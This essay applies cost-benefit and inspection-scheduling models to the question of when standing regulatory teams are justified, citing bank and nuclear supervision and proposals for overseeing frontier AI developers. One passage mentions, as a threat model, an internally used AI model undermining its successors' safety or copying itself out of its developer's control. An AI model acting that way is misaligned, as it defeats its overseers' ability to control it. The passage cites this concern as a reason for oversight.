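# When the Cost of Accidents Justifies Dedicated Continuous Regulatory Supervision

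## What dedicated continuous supervision is and what it must be worth

In dedicated continuous supervision, a government agency assigns a standing team of officials to gather information about one firm all year. American nuclear power plants and the largest American banks operate under it. Most other firms deal with their regulators only occasionally, when they file a report, receive an inspector or ask permission to sell a new product. A standing team costs far more, both for the agency that employs it and for the firm that has to answer its questions. People commonly say this is worth paying for if accidents at the firm are costly enough, but that doesn't specify how costly they must be.

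Bank supervision in the United States goes back to the early 1800s, but the general question of when supervision is justified comes from recent writing on artificial intelligence. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills asked when supervision is a suitable policy at all, with a focus on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. He would use supervision only where it can achieve the regulatory goal, no other approach can, and the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion. Michael Bennett, an AI governance researcher, argued that dedicated continuous supervision is so expensive that only very high accident costs justify it.

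### Access and discretion

Supervision is narrower than regulation in general. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's short summary of his paper, defines it by two powers. Officials may obtain non-public information from a firm outside any formal investigation, and they may use their own judgement about what to do with it. The first power lets them read internal documents, interview employees at any level and observe internal meetings. The second lets an official who dislikes what she finds offer informal advice, require a change in how the firm works, delay a product or begin enforcement. In practice the first power brings some of the second with it, because an official who may ask for anything has to use her judgement about what to ask for.

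An official's advice carries little weight unless a penalty backs it. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former governor of the US Federal Reserve, traces how bank supervisors acquired such penalties. Under the National Banking Act of 1863, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, could close a bank that broke the statute, but it had few milder remedies. Its examiners used the threat of closure to demand changes in practices that were imprudent but lawful. If a bank ignored them and had otherwise kept to the statute, the agency had no legal response. Congress added milder remedies in 1966, when it authorized cease-and-desist orders and the removal of bank officials, and in 1978, when it authorized fines. According to Tarullo, most of what supervisors tell a bank is still not legally binding, though banks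 usually act on it.

### Continuous and dedicated

Supervision can be more or less continuous. At its lightest, a regulator reviews a firm once, when the firm wants approval for something. Supervision of large banks is near the other extreme. The banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors spend most of their time reading them. Supervisors also ask unscheduled questions and meet regularly with the bank's people, from board members to specialists in a single line of business. These meetings can reveal things the reports don't cover, such as how managers persuaded themselves to accept a particular risk. Occasionally, supervisors also examine one subject in depth.

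Some of the flow of information can be automatic. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American securities dealers under government oversight, receives a report of every transaction in US securities markets and searches the data by algorithm for signs of manipulation. This monitoring is in one sense as continuous as possible, but an algorithm can only search data that arrive in a standard form, so such a feed is poor at catching problems nobody foresaw. It can also run without any supervisor in the sense above.

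"Dedicated" means that the same officials work on one firm long enough to learn its systems, managers and habits. Both sides know they will be dealing with each other again next month, so the firm has a reason to be forthcoming and the officials have a reason not to waste its time.

Such officials do not have to work inside the firm. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tends to station its examiners at the largest banks, while British bank regulators tend not to, and little in banking requires an official to be in the building. A nuclear plant is different, because much of what an inspector needs to see there is physical.

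### A bank team and a resident inspector

At the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve supervised 3,316 community banking organisations, with combined assets of $3.1 trillion, and the country's eight largest and most complex banks, with combined assets of $16.7 trillion, according to its *Supervisory Developments*. The Federal Reserve's *Global Systemically Important Banks* (2026) lists JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs among the eight.

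The Federal Reserve has a Dedicated Supervisory Team for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. In 2014, 15 to 20 staff worked exclusively on each company. Today's teams may well be smaller. Tarullo cites an October 2025 plan to cut the Federal Reserve's supervision staff by 30 per cent, though the cut need not fall evenly on every team.

The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), an internal handbook for supervising these banks, describes the work. (LISCC, for Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, is the programme's old name.) A team has a lead and typically two deputies, and it is the bank's main point of contact. It routinely monitors the bank by meeting managers, analysing internal management reports, and reviewing the findings of auditors and other agencies. This is how the team learns that the bank has a new product, has changed its strategy,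 or has exceeded its own risk limits.

An examination is more formal than monitoring. It has a start date, an end date, a written scope and an examiner in charge, and afterwards the bank receives a letter that may list defects it has to correct. Examiners look first at whether the bank manages its risks competently, and examine the underlying data when a question is important enough or the bank's own account seems inadequate. If monitoring reveals an urgent problem, supervisors can propose an expedited examination, with three to five examiners and less paperwork. Supervisors rate the bank at the end of the year. The Federal Reserve counts only examinations toward the rating, so monitoring affects it mainly by showing examiners where to look.

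These teams work alongside other groups that specialise in subjects such as capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) or liquidity (a bank's ability to pay out cash when creditors ask for it). The specialist groups examine several of the eight banks on the same question to compare them. Each bank also has a liquidity specialist who belongs to the liquidity group and not to the team dedicated to that bank. The figure of 15 to 20 therefore understates how many officials work on one large bank, and a cost estimate should include the specialists' time.

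In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced that five regional leaders would take charge of supervisory work now divided among twelve regional Reserve Banks. Examiners will continue to supervise their current banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

The equivalent in nuclear power is the resident inspector, an employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose permanent office is at a power plant. Resident inspectors spend much of their time walking through the plant to check the condition of equipment. They also read the control-room logs, watch operators test safety systems, attend the plant's meetings and follow up on faults that its workers have reported. Specialists from the commission's regional offices visit to inspect particular subjects,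 so here too the people on site are only part of the staff needed to supervise a plant.

### The cheaper forms of regulation

Periodic inspection means checks at set intervals or at set events. It works well when a firm's condition changes little between visits. A yearly inspection may come too early or too late to catch a problem that develops in weeks, and a firm that knows the date can clean up just before it.

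Product approval concentrates nearly all scrutiny at one moment. A regulator studies a new medicine closely before anyone may sell it, and afterwards audits the factory from time to time. This suits an industry whose dangers are mostly visible in the product before launch, but it is a poor fit for banking and nuclear power. A bank can become dangerous without launching anything, and nuclear accidents have happened during routine operation.

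Fixed rules cost even less to check. A rule might require a bank to fund a certain share of its lending with its owners' money. But Tarullo explains that nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so regulators set requirements for proxies such as capital and liquidity. A bank can meet these requirements while its risk grows elsewhere. Now that the rules are so extensive, he sees the distinctive job of supervisors as detecting activities that add risk in this way, whether deliberately or accidentally.

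Large banks and nuclear plants are subject to fixed rules, approvals and scheduled inspections as well as dedicated continuous supervision. The other measures would remain if a government abolished this supervision, so a calculation of its worth should count only the benefit it adds to them.

### Counting the benefit

Tarullo also points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. Supervisors cannot aim for perfect safety, because a bank that took no risk would make no loans to households or businesses. One way to decide how much safety to require is cost-benefit analysis, in which the analyst values a policy's good and bad effects in money and checks whether the good effects are larger. The Federal Reserve applies a similar test to individual parts of its work. For example, it may examine several of the eight banks together when it judges that the gain in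 soundness or stability outweighs the cost to the banks and to itself.

For accidents, we need to estimate the expected harm per year, which is the sum of each possible accident's probability that year times its cost to society. An accident that would cost $500 million and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening this year contributes $5 million. The actual loss from that accident in a given year is either zero or $500 million, but over many years or many similar firms, losses average about $5 million per firm per year.

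Accidents also kill people, so the analyst needs a common unit to add deaths to property damage. Government economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This is not a price on the life of any identified person. US agencies have in recent years used values of roughly $10 million to $14 million.

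Dedicated continuous supervision should be compared with the next-best regime, the cheaper form of regulation that would otherwise apply. Its benefit is only the harm it prevents beyond that regime. Its extra costs over that regime are the pay and overheads of the additional officials, the firm's spending on answering and satisfying them (compliance cost), and the value society loses when supervision delays or prevents useful activity (forgone benefit). Agencies often bill firms for their officials' time. This changes who pays but not the total, so an analyst who included the salaries in both the agency's budget and the firm's expenses would count them twice.

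Write H for expected harm under the next-best regime, and S, K and F for the extra staff cost, compliance cost and forgone benefit. Supervision pays for itself if it reduces expected harm by at least the fraction

(S + K + F) / H

which is the break-even reduction.

An imaginary firm under periodic inspection has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a serious accident that would kill 200 people and do $8 billion of other damage. At $10 million a life, the deaths come to $2 billion, so the accident would cost $10 billion and adds $10 million a year to expected harm. The firm also has a 1 in 50 chance each year of a small accident costing $100 million, which adds $2 million. H is therefore $12 million a year. A dedicated team would add $1.5 million in staff, $1 million in compliance costs and $0.5 million in forgone benefit, a total of $3 million a year, so it would have to reduce H by 3/12, or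 25 per cent, to break even. Valuing a life at $13 million would lower that only to about 24 per cent, because most of the damage in this example is to property.

If the team reduces the chance of the serious accident to 1 in 1,500 and does nothing about the small one, it saves about $3.3 million a year, which is just enough to justify having it. Reducing the chance only to 1 in 1,250 would save $2 million a year, which is too little.

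The choice of baseline can affect the estimated benefit more than all of this. Suppose the firm's expected harm would be $60 million a year with no regulation, and periodic inspection already removes $48 million of that. An advocate who compared the supervised firm with an unregulated one would claim a benefit of more than $51 million, although the team added only $3.3 million.

The same firm shows why the size of the accident matters so much. The probabilities and the $3 million of extra cost stay fixed, and only the cost of the serious accident changes.

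| Cost of the serious accident | Expected harm per year | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3 million | 100% |
| $10 billion | $12 million | 25% |
| $100 billion | $102 million | about 3% |

At an accident cost of $1 billion, the team would have to prevent every accident of both kinds just to cover its own cost, while at $100 billion it could miss many of them and still be worth the money.

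But a high accident cost is not enough to justify a dedicated team. If the $100 billion accident has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, it adds only $100,000 to expected annual harm. The firm's total is then $2.1 million, which is less than the team costs, so even a team that prevented all of it would not be worth the money. The cost of an accident therefore has to be weighted by its probability, and for rare disasters the probability is usually the number people know least about. It is also hard to estimate how much a team would reduce the harm. The break-even figure helps a little, because it is easier to judge whether the reduction is plausibly at least 3 per cent, or 25 per cent, than to estimate its size.

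## The case that high accident costs and few firms justify it

Bennett gives three reasons for wanting dedicated continuous supervision: firms game predictable rules, complex firms are hard for outsiders to understand, and safety can worsen quickly. Two conditions together justify the expense: accidents are very costly, and there are few firms to supervise. He thinks that banking, nuclear power and frontier AI development meet both.

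In the cost-benefit calculation, gaming, complexity and speed affect how much more harm a standing team would prevent than a cheaper regime would. The cost of accidents affects how much harm there is to prevent. The number of firms affects the total cost of supervision, though it is less obvious that this should change the decision.

### Why a standing team might prevent more harm

The more predictable a reporting requirement is, the more easily a firm can satisfy it while defeating its purpose. Bennett proposes a supervisor who may ask for anything, since a firm cannot easily prepare for a question it doesn't expect. He points to finance, where firms have a record of gaming regulation, but admits he doesn't know what makes an industry prone to gaming or whether the AI industry is.

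*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares detailed rules for AI developers with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure. Detailed rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. For example, a rule that names a particular safety test encourages developers to prepare for that test, and it stays in force after researchers devise a better one. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight of how companies follow them, then moving toward detailed rules over time. Their advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. On this view, the need for close oversight is greatest early in an industry's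 life. Banking doesn't fit this pattern very well, since it has had detailed rules for decades and its supervisors still look for risks those rules miss.

Companies can also game a duty to report accidents, because they are the first to decide whether it applies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI also has not said whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the duty's unclear scope may be part of the reason, so this is not good evidence that OpenAI gamed the rule. But officials with access to the company's incident records would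 not have had to rely on its interpretation of the law.

Part of Bennett's argument from complexity is that a regulator needs several people working full time on a large bank just to keep up with it. Limiting those people to a few fixed examinations a year would probably waste much of their time, so a team dedicated to one firm tends to watch it continuously.

AI developers are also hard to understand because nobody has an agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor's core is likely to be damaged, and banks have standard estimates of how much they could lose on a bad day. Bennett thinks the lack of such a measure for AI favours flexible supervision over fixed rules. It probably does, but it also makes a team's benefit harder to show, because officials could spend a year with a developer and still not know whether it had become safer.

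Much of what outsiders learn about a complex company comes from talking to its staff. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a private, voluntary programme in which people from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees matter because they tell outsiders what they have overlooked. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen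 these relationships over time. A government supervisor with the powers that Wills describes would not need the company's permission to talk to its staff.

Bennett concedes that even with full access, dozens of officials could not read everything a large company produces. They would rely on the company to select and summarise material, and its staff could still evade them by talking privately in person. He answers that evasion is an even greater problem for every other kind of regulation. That is a good answer to someone who prefers periodic inspection, but it doesn't establish how much a team would catch.

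Bennett argues that supervision should be more continuous where safety can deteriorate faster. AI companies concentrate their safety tests around the release of new models, but he expects the most serious risks to arise earlier, when a company uses its most advanced models internally for its own research. Such a model might undermine the safety of its successors or copy itself out of the company's control, or someone might steal it.

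Leicht's *Send Them In* argues similarly that many of the worst risks come from decisions such as how to set up a training run, long before the public can use the resulting model. He proposes that a few people from an outside organisation work permanently at each developer, where they would read internal messages and logs and ask to talk to executives. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also argues that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or their uses. Such a law would make a standing team possible, but it could equally rely on a yearly audit.

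### A formula for the condition

An inequality makes Bennett's condition about accident costs more exact. Supervision is worth having when

r × H > C + B

H is still the firm's expected harm under the next-best regime, and r is the share of it that supervision would remove. C is the extra staff cost plus the compliance cost. B is the forgone benefit plus the harm from supervisors' own errors, such as ordering a change that makes the firm less safe. The break-even reduction is now (C + B) / H. If supervisors' errors at the imaginary firm caused $1 million of harm a year, the break-even reduction would rise from 25 to 33 per cent.

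A large enough H can make up for a very small r, so Bennett's argument depends heavily on the stakes. He assumes that the stakes for AI are at least comparable to those in banking and nuclear power. But no value of H can make up for an r of zero, and regulatory capture could push r toward zero.

Wills's necessity test considers many of the same factors without assigning them monetary values. In the formula, supervision that can achieve the regulator's aim has a substantial r. If no other approach can achieve that aim, H remains large even under the best alternative. The aim must also outweigh the risks of discretion, which mostly belong in B. Wills mentions that officials may act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, delay useful innovations, or attract hackers who want the companies' secrets. Officials may also become too deferential to the companies, which would lower r.

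The test and the formula can give different results. Suppose a strict rule and a standing team would prevent the same accidents, but the rule blocks $50 million a year of useful activity and the team would cost $10 million a year. Taken literally, the necessity test rules out the team, because the rule already achieves the aim. Under the formula, replacing the rule with the team is justified, because it would recover the $50 million of activity and so make B negative. Wills avoids this problem for AI by defining the aim broadly. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* calls for regulation that limits the risks of AI while keeping the benefits of innovation, so a rule that blocked too much would not achieve the aim. The test also doesn't explicitly include C, so a team could pass it and still cost more than the harm it prevented.

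Wills sees another benefit that a single-year calculation would leave out. Many of the most serious risks from AI are still speculative, and supervisors could learn about the industry now without imposing strict rules, then tighten control quickly if evidence of danger appeared. Bennett likewise expects dedicated teams to build expertise that improves later policy. The value of this learning depends on what the officials discover, and some of it would come from better regulation of other firms, so an analysis of one firm's H alone would omit it.

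### When continuous watching beats periodic inspection

A regulator worried about fast-moving problems could assign a permanent team or just inspect more often. Engineers have studied a version of this choice since 1963, when Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published *Optimum Checking Procedures*. They considered a system that can fail without anyone noticing. Checking it more often costs more but detects a failure sooner.

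The same reasoning applies to a firm where problems keep arising. Suppose they arise λ times a year on average, each costs society d per year until someone finds it, and each inspection costs k, including the firm's own expenses. If the regulator inspects every T years, inspections cost k/T a year. A problem that arises at a random moment between two inspections waits half the interval on average, as the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* explains, so it does dT/2 of damage. The total yearly cost is

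k/T + λdT/2

A longer interval saves on inspections but lets problems do more damage. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at an interval of

T = √(2k/λd)

At that interval the total is √(2kλd) a year. A permanent team that found every problem immediately would leave no undetected damage, so it is the better choice if it costs less than that.

For example, suppose an inspection costs $1 million and two problems arise each year. If an undetected problem costs $100 million per year, the best interval between inspections is 0.1 year, or about five weeks, and the threshold for a permanent team is $20 million a year. If it costs only $1 million per year, the best interval rises to one year and the threshold falls to $2 million a year.

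So when problems become a hundred times as costly, the threshold rises only tenfold, because the regulator can inspect more often. The permanent team looks much better if we assume the regulator doesn't adjust. If undetected problems cost $100 million per year and inspections remain annual, the inspections and the undetected damage together cost $101 million a year. A team costing $30 million is far cheaper than that, but it costs $10 million a year more than inspecting every five weeks, even counting the damage that goes undetected between inspections. Anyone who argues for a team because annual inspections have failed should first check whether more frequent inspections would solve the problem.

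The model gives the same result as the formula r × H > C + B. With inspections every five weeks, the $20 million consists of $10 million for inspections and $10 million of undetected damage, which is H. For a team that misses nothing, r is 1. C is the team's cost beyond the $10 million of inspections it replaces, and B is not in the model. The team is therefore worthwhile if C is less than $10 million, which again means a total cost below $20 million.

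The model makes some strong assumptions about problems and inspections. Problems are assumed to arise at a steady average rate, and each does damage steadily. Every inspection finds all of them, the permanent team never misses any, and the firm fixes them immediately. The firm also doesn't change its behaviour when it knows an inspector is coming.

Suppose instead that the firm hides its problems before each scheduled visit. The regulator could make a visit equally likely on any day, however recent the last one. With the same number of inspections, problems would go undetected for twice as long on average. The lowest possible total would rise by about 41 per cent, from $20 million to $28 million a year in the costlier example. If surprise visits stop the hiding, gaming the timetable can raise the threshold for a permanent team by at most about 41 per cent. Surprise visits would not help if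 the firm knew which documents the inspectors always read.

Some problems come to light without an inspection. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* covers a system that shows symptoms some time after it fails, so an inspection is useful only between the failure and the first symptoms. *Suboptimal Poisson checking processes with a bounded loss function* (1997) covers a mathematically similar case, where the loss stops growing after a certain time. Either feature can weaken the case for continuous supervision. If an undetected problem costs $1 million per year and always reveals itself after six months, two problems a year do $1 million of damage with no inspections at all. This is cheaper than any schedule of inspections, so a permanent team is worthwhile only if it costs less than $1 million a year, rather than $2 million.

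The regulator also needs to know how often problems arise. A 1996 research report by the US Federal Railroad Administration calculates how often to inspect a large population of similar units so that, with a chosen level of confidence, no more than a chosen percentage have failed. It assumes a uniform failure rate, which is much easier to estimate from thousands of similar units than from eight banks or a handful of AI developers. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* deals with an unknown failure probability by choosing the schedule with the lowest worst-case expected cost.

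### Problems that turn catastrophic after a delay

The accidents people most want to prevent often do their harm suddenly rather than steadily. A crack in a pipe, for example, may do no harm until the pipe bursts. *An asymptotical method to estimate the parameters of a deteriorating system* (2013) models this process in two stages, from good condition to damage and then from damage to failure. An inspection that finds the damage allows a repair before the system fails.

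Suppose each problem is harmless for a fixed delay w and then causes an accident that costs L. Inspecting at intervals of w would catch every problem in time, at a cost of k/w a year. With a longer interval T, a share 1 − w/T of the problems would cause accidents before the next inspection. The total yearly cost would be

k/T + λL(1 − w/T) = λL + (k − λLw)/T

If k is less than λLw, shortening the inspection interval T lowers the total cost until T reaches w. Shortening it further adds cost without preventing more accidents. If k is greater than λLw, the cheapest option is never to inspect and to accept the accidents. The lowest achievable cost is therefore the smaller of k/w and λL, and a permanent team that prevented every accident would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile.

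The table gives this threshold for invented numbers, again with inspections at $1 million each and two problems a year.

| Delay before the accident | Threshold if an accident costs $50 million | Threshold if an accident costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 year | $10 million | $10 million |
| One week | $52 million | $52 million |
| One day | $100 million | $365 million |

When the delay is a week or longer, making the accident a hundred times as costly doesn't raise the threshold, because sufficiently frequent inspections already prevent every accident. The cost of the accident matters in the one-day case only because daily inspections would cost more than two $50 million accidents a year. In this model, costly accidents justify some form of prevention, and a short delay makes a permanent team preferable to inspections. The model therefore gives Bennett's point about speed more importance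 than his summary does, where costly accidents are the condition that justifies the expense.

The size of the accident matters more if inspections are unreliable. Suppose each inspection has an even chance of missing a problem, independently of the others, and the delay is 0.1 year. The regulator would want three inspections within each delay for a $50 million accident and nine for a $5 billion accident. The threshold for a team that missed nothing would be about $43 million for the smaller accident and $110 million for the larger one. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves for the best schedule under more general conditions. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* gives a rule for whether fallible inspections are worth making, based on the penalty costs and the chance of detecting a failure.

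However, one inspector's misses are unlikely to be independent. If she overlooked a problem in January because the firm's summary left it out, she will probably overlook it in March for the same reason. Better information would then help more than extra inspections, which would achieve little. A team that knows the firm well might recognise a problem that a visitor would never see, so Bennett's point about complexity could favour dedicated staff even when problems develop slowly. But daily supervision won't help if the team overlooks the same problem as the visitor.

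When inspections are frequent enough, they are largely the same as supervision by a dedicated team. A regulator that inspected the same bank every week would assign people who already knew the bank, and they would have little time for anything else.

### Whether the number of firms matters

Bennett argues that the cost of dedicated continuous supervision is manageable only for a relatively small number of firms. He counts 54 nuclear power plants in the United States, eight bank holding companies under the fullest version of Federal Reserve supervision, and three to six American companies at the frontier of AI.

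But if each firm adds its own expected harm, the benefits and costs of supervision both grow with the number of firms. If a team prevents $5 million of harm at one firm for $3 million, a hundred teams at a hundred similar firms prevent $500 million of harm for $300 million, and the net gain rises from $2 million to $200 million. The number of firms therefore cannot by itself make supervision a bad investment.

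The number of firms can matter when total harm is fixed, because more firms then means less harm at each. Suppose an industry causes $100 million of expected harm a year, and a supervisory team assigned to one firm costs $3 million a year and prevents a quarter of that firm's harm. If there are five equal firms, each accounts for $20 million of harm, so a team prevents $5 million and is worth its cost. If there are fifty, each accounts for $2 million, so a team prevents only $0.5 million, which is less than it costs.

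Banking looks more like this. The eight largest American banks have average assets of about $2.1 trillion, while the community banking organisations under the Federal Reserve average less than $1 billion. Assets are only a rough guide to the harm a failure would do, but the gap is more than two-thousandfold. Giving each of the 3,316 community organisations a team of 15 would take about 50,000 people, but the stronger objection is that each team would have little harm to prevent.

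The number of firms also matters when good supervisors are scarce. Once a regulator has hired the best people available, it must pay more for the next team or accept a weaker one, so C rises or r falls with each additional firm. Charging the firms for supervision can relieve a shortage of public money, but it helps less with a shortage of people who understand frontier AI. Governments have to compete for those people with the companies they would supervise.

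In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for US federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) expects a shortage of this kind. ARI would create a dedicated oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. The proposal covers only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year and have used, or are using, at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a single model. ARI expects the work to grow as more companies pass these thresholds and each company has more models and more kinds of risk to examine. It believes the government can maintain enough expertise but probably cannot examine every developer continuously. Accredited private firms would take on some of the examinations if a reliable market for them developed, while government examiners would keep a share of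 the work in every area of risk.

Supervising one more developer may be worth the cost even when the regulator is short of staff. But the regulator then has to choose, and should send its people where each of them prevents the most harm. Bennett suggests something similar when he proposes lighter supervision for firms below a threshold.

He also expects AI capabilities to become cheaper to reproduce, which could bring many more developers to a dangerous level. Whether each would justify its own supervisory team depends on how the harm is distributed among them. If fifty companies could each cause the same catastrophe with the same probability, expected harm per company would not fall, and each would have as strong a claim to a team as the first five did. The shortage of staff would then be much more serious, because any company left out would be a large unsupervised risk. If the same total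 danger were instead spread across fifty companies, most of them might not justify a team.

### Whether existing regimes are evidence

Bennett works out when dedicated continuous supervision is suitable by asking why banking and nuclear power have it and other industries don't. He warns that the method is risky, because a regime may exist for political reasons, such as the salience of nuclear disasters, rather than because it is worth its cost.

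Having only two examples is also a problem, because if banking and nuclear power share all five of the features he discusses, comparing them cannot show which features matter. An industry with very costly accidents but problems that develop slowly would be more informative. Under the inspection model, frequent visits might be enough there, whereas a permanent team would be justified if accident costs were the only test.

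American slaughterhouses are an awkward case for Bennett's claim that the full package exists only in nuclear power and finance. Federal law requires government inspectors to be present when federally inspected slaughterhouses are operating. There are hundreds of these slaughterhouses, and an accident at one would normally cost far less than a banking crisis or a reactor meltdown. The inspectors mostly examine animals, carcasses and hygiene rather than managers' decisions, so their work is only partly comparable to the supervision of a large bank. Still, governments sometimes post officials permanently at firms that are numerous and can't cause enormous accidents. Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in 1906 during a public outcry over Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which supports Bennett's warning about politics.

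Bank supervision has lasted for generations, which shows that a government can recruit the staff and that banks can operate under it. Its survival despite the cost to powerful firms is also some evidence that it does something useful, since firms have good reason to expose waste in regulation they dislike. But established firms may also value a regime that new competitors cannot afford, and politicians have little reason to abolish supervision when voters would blame them for the next accident. The regime's long life is therefore much weaker evidence about r, the share of harm that supervision removes. Estimating r requires comparing outcomes at similar firms under more and less supervision.

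## The case that other instruments give enough safety for less

Critics of dedicated continuous supervision often prefer to make firms pay for the harm they cause, have them insure against it, or let an industry police itself. If such a tool works, it weakens the case for adding a team, because it reduces H, the expected harm the team could prevent. At the imaginary firm, a team had to prevent 25 per cent of the $12 million expected harm to break even. If better insurance first cut the harm to $6 million, the team would have to prevent half of what was left.

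### Liability or regulation

A firm is liable when courts can make it compensate the people it harms. Liability gives it a reason to prevent accidents even if nobody is watching. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that the choice between liability and safety regulation depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

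Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, because a firm tends to understand its own operations better than an official does. If the firm expects to pay for accidents, it will use what it knows to find the cheapest way of preventing them. A regulator who knows less may demand useless precautions and overlook important ones.

Running costs also seem to favour liability, because courts have work only after an accident, while a regulator has to pay its staff even in years when nothing goes wrong. But each lawsuit is expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the compensation that American courts award, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. If that holds for large accidents, each dollar that reaches a victim costs another dollar to deliver,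 and a team that prevents an accident also saves this expense.

The other two factors often favour regulation. A firm may never face a lawsuit if each victim loses little, the harm appears years later, or nobody can prove what caused it. Banking is an extreme case, since a worker who loses her job in the recession after a banking crisis has nobody to sue. After a reactor accident, doctors usually can't tell which later cancers the radiation caused.

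Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Each makes up for some of the other's failures, because regulators lack full information and firms may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay damages.

Regulation in Shavell's sense only has to constrain a firm before an accident happens, and fixed rules or periodic inspections can do that. His argument supports some regulation of a firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for, but not a permanent team in particular. On his terms, the best argument for a team is that officials who read a firm's documents and talk to its staff every week close some of the usual gap between what they know and what the firm knows.

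### A firm too small to pay for its accidents

A firm can't pay out more than it has. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that it will therefore treat any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. A firm worth $10 billion that could cause $1 trillion of damage has the same financial reason to take care as one that could cause only $10 billion.

Suppose a precaution would reduce the yearly chance of the $1 trillion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Society would gain $500 million a year on average, but the firm's own expected payments would fall by only $5 million. The firm would refuse to spend $50 million a year on the precaution, even though the benefit to society is ten times the cost.

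The firm would still take some care. Suppose that doubling its spending on safety always halves the chance of the accident, and that spending $100 million a year would make the chance 1 in 1,000. If it spends x, the chance is c/x, where c is $100,000. If it would have to pay A after an accident, it chooses x to minimise

x + cA/x

which gives x = √(cA). The table shows the result for firms of three sizes, all capable of the same $1 trillion accident.

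| What the firm could pay | Yearly spending on safety | Yearly chance of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $32 million | 1 in 320 |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 trillion | $320 million | 1 in 3,200 |

The largest firm bears the whole cost of the accident, so it spends the amount on safety that is best for society. The $10 billion firm spends a tenth as much, and the harm it can be expected to cause is about $3.2 billion a year instead of $320 million.

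These figures assume strict liability, where a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care pays nothing. Shavell shows that this can lead a firm to take proper care even if it couldn't pay for all the harm. In the example, a court would set proper care at $320 million of spending a year, and a firm with at least $250 billion would find it cheaper to comply than to risk being sued. The $10 billion firm would find it cheaper to ignore the standard, because it would then face $32 million a year in precautions and about $32 million in expected liability, together a fifth of the cost of complying.

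A negligence rule also requires the court to know what proper care is, and that would be hard to know for AI without an agreed measure of safety.

### Insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Insurance could in principle solve the problem, because an insurer liable for the whole accident would charge the firm for the whole risk. But a firm that can't pay for its accidents has little reason to buy full cover. If a $1 trillion accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, fair cover would cost $1 billion a year. A firm that could pay only $10 billion in damages would be spending $990 million of that to cover harm it would otherwise not have to pay for.

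A government can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, but tends to weaken the firm's incentive to take care when they can't. His 1986 paper gives the example of an electric utility that trains reactor operators. If the insurer can't tell how good the training is, it can't charge less for better training, so the utility has less reason to provide it. To find out, the insurer would have to send people into the plant, and the utility would then pay part of the cost of supervision through a higher premium.

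The United States has required insurance for nuclear power since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, but a serious accident could cost more than they or their insurers could pay. Since 2024, the owner of each large plant has had to buy $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, paying up to about $158 million per reactor over several years. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers total roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress has promised to consider further compensation for victims but has set no money aside.

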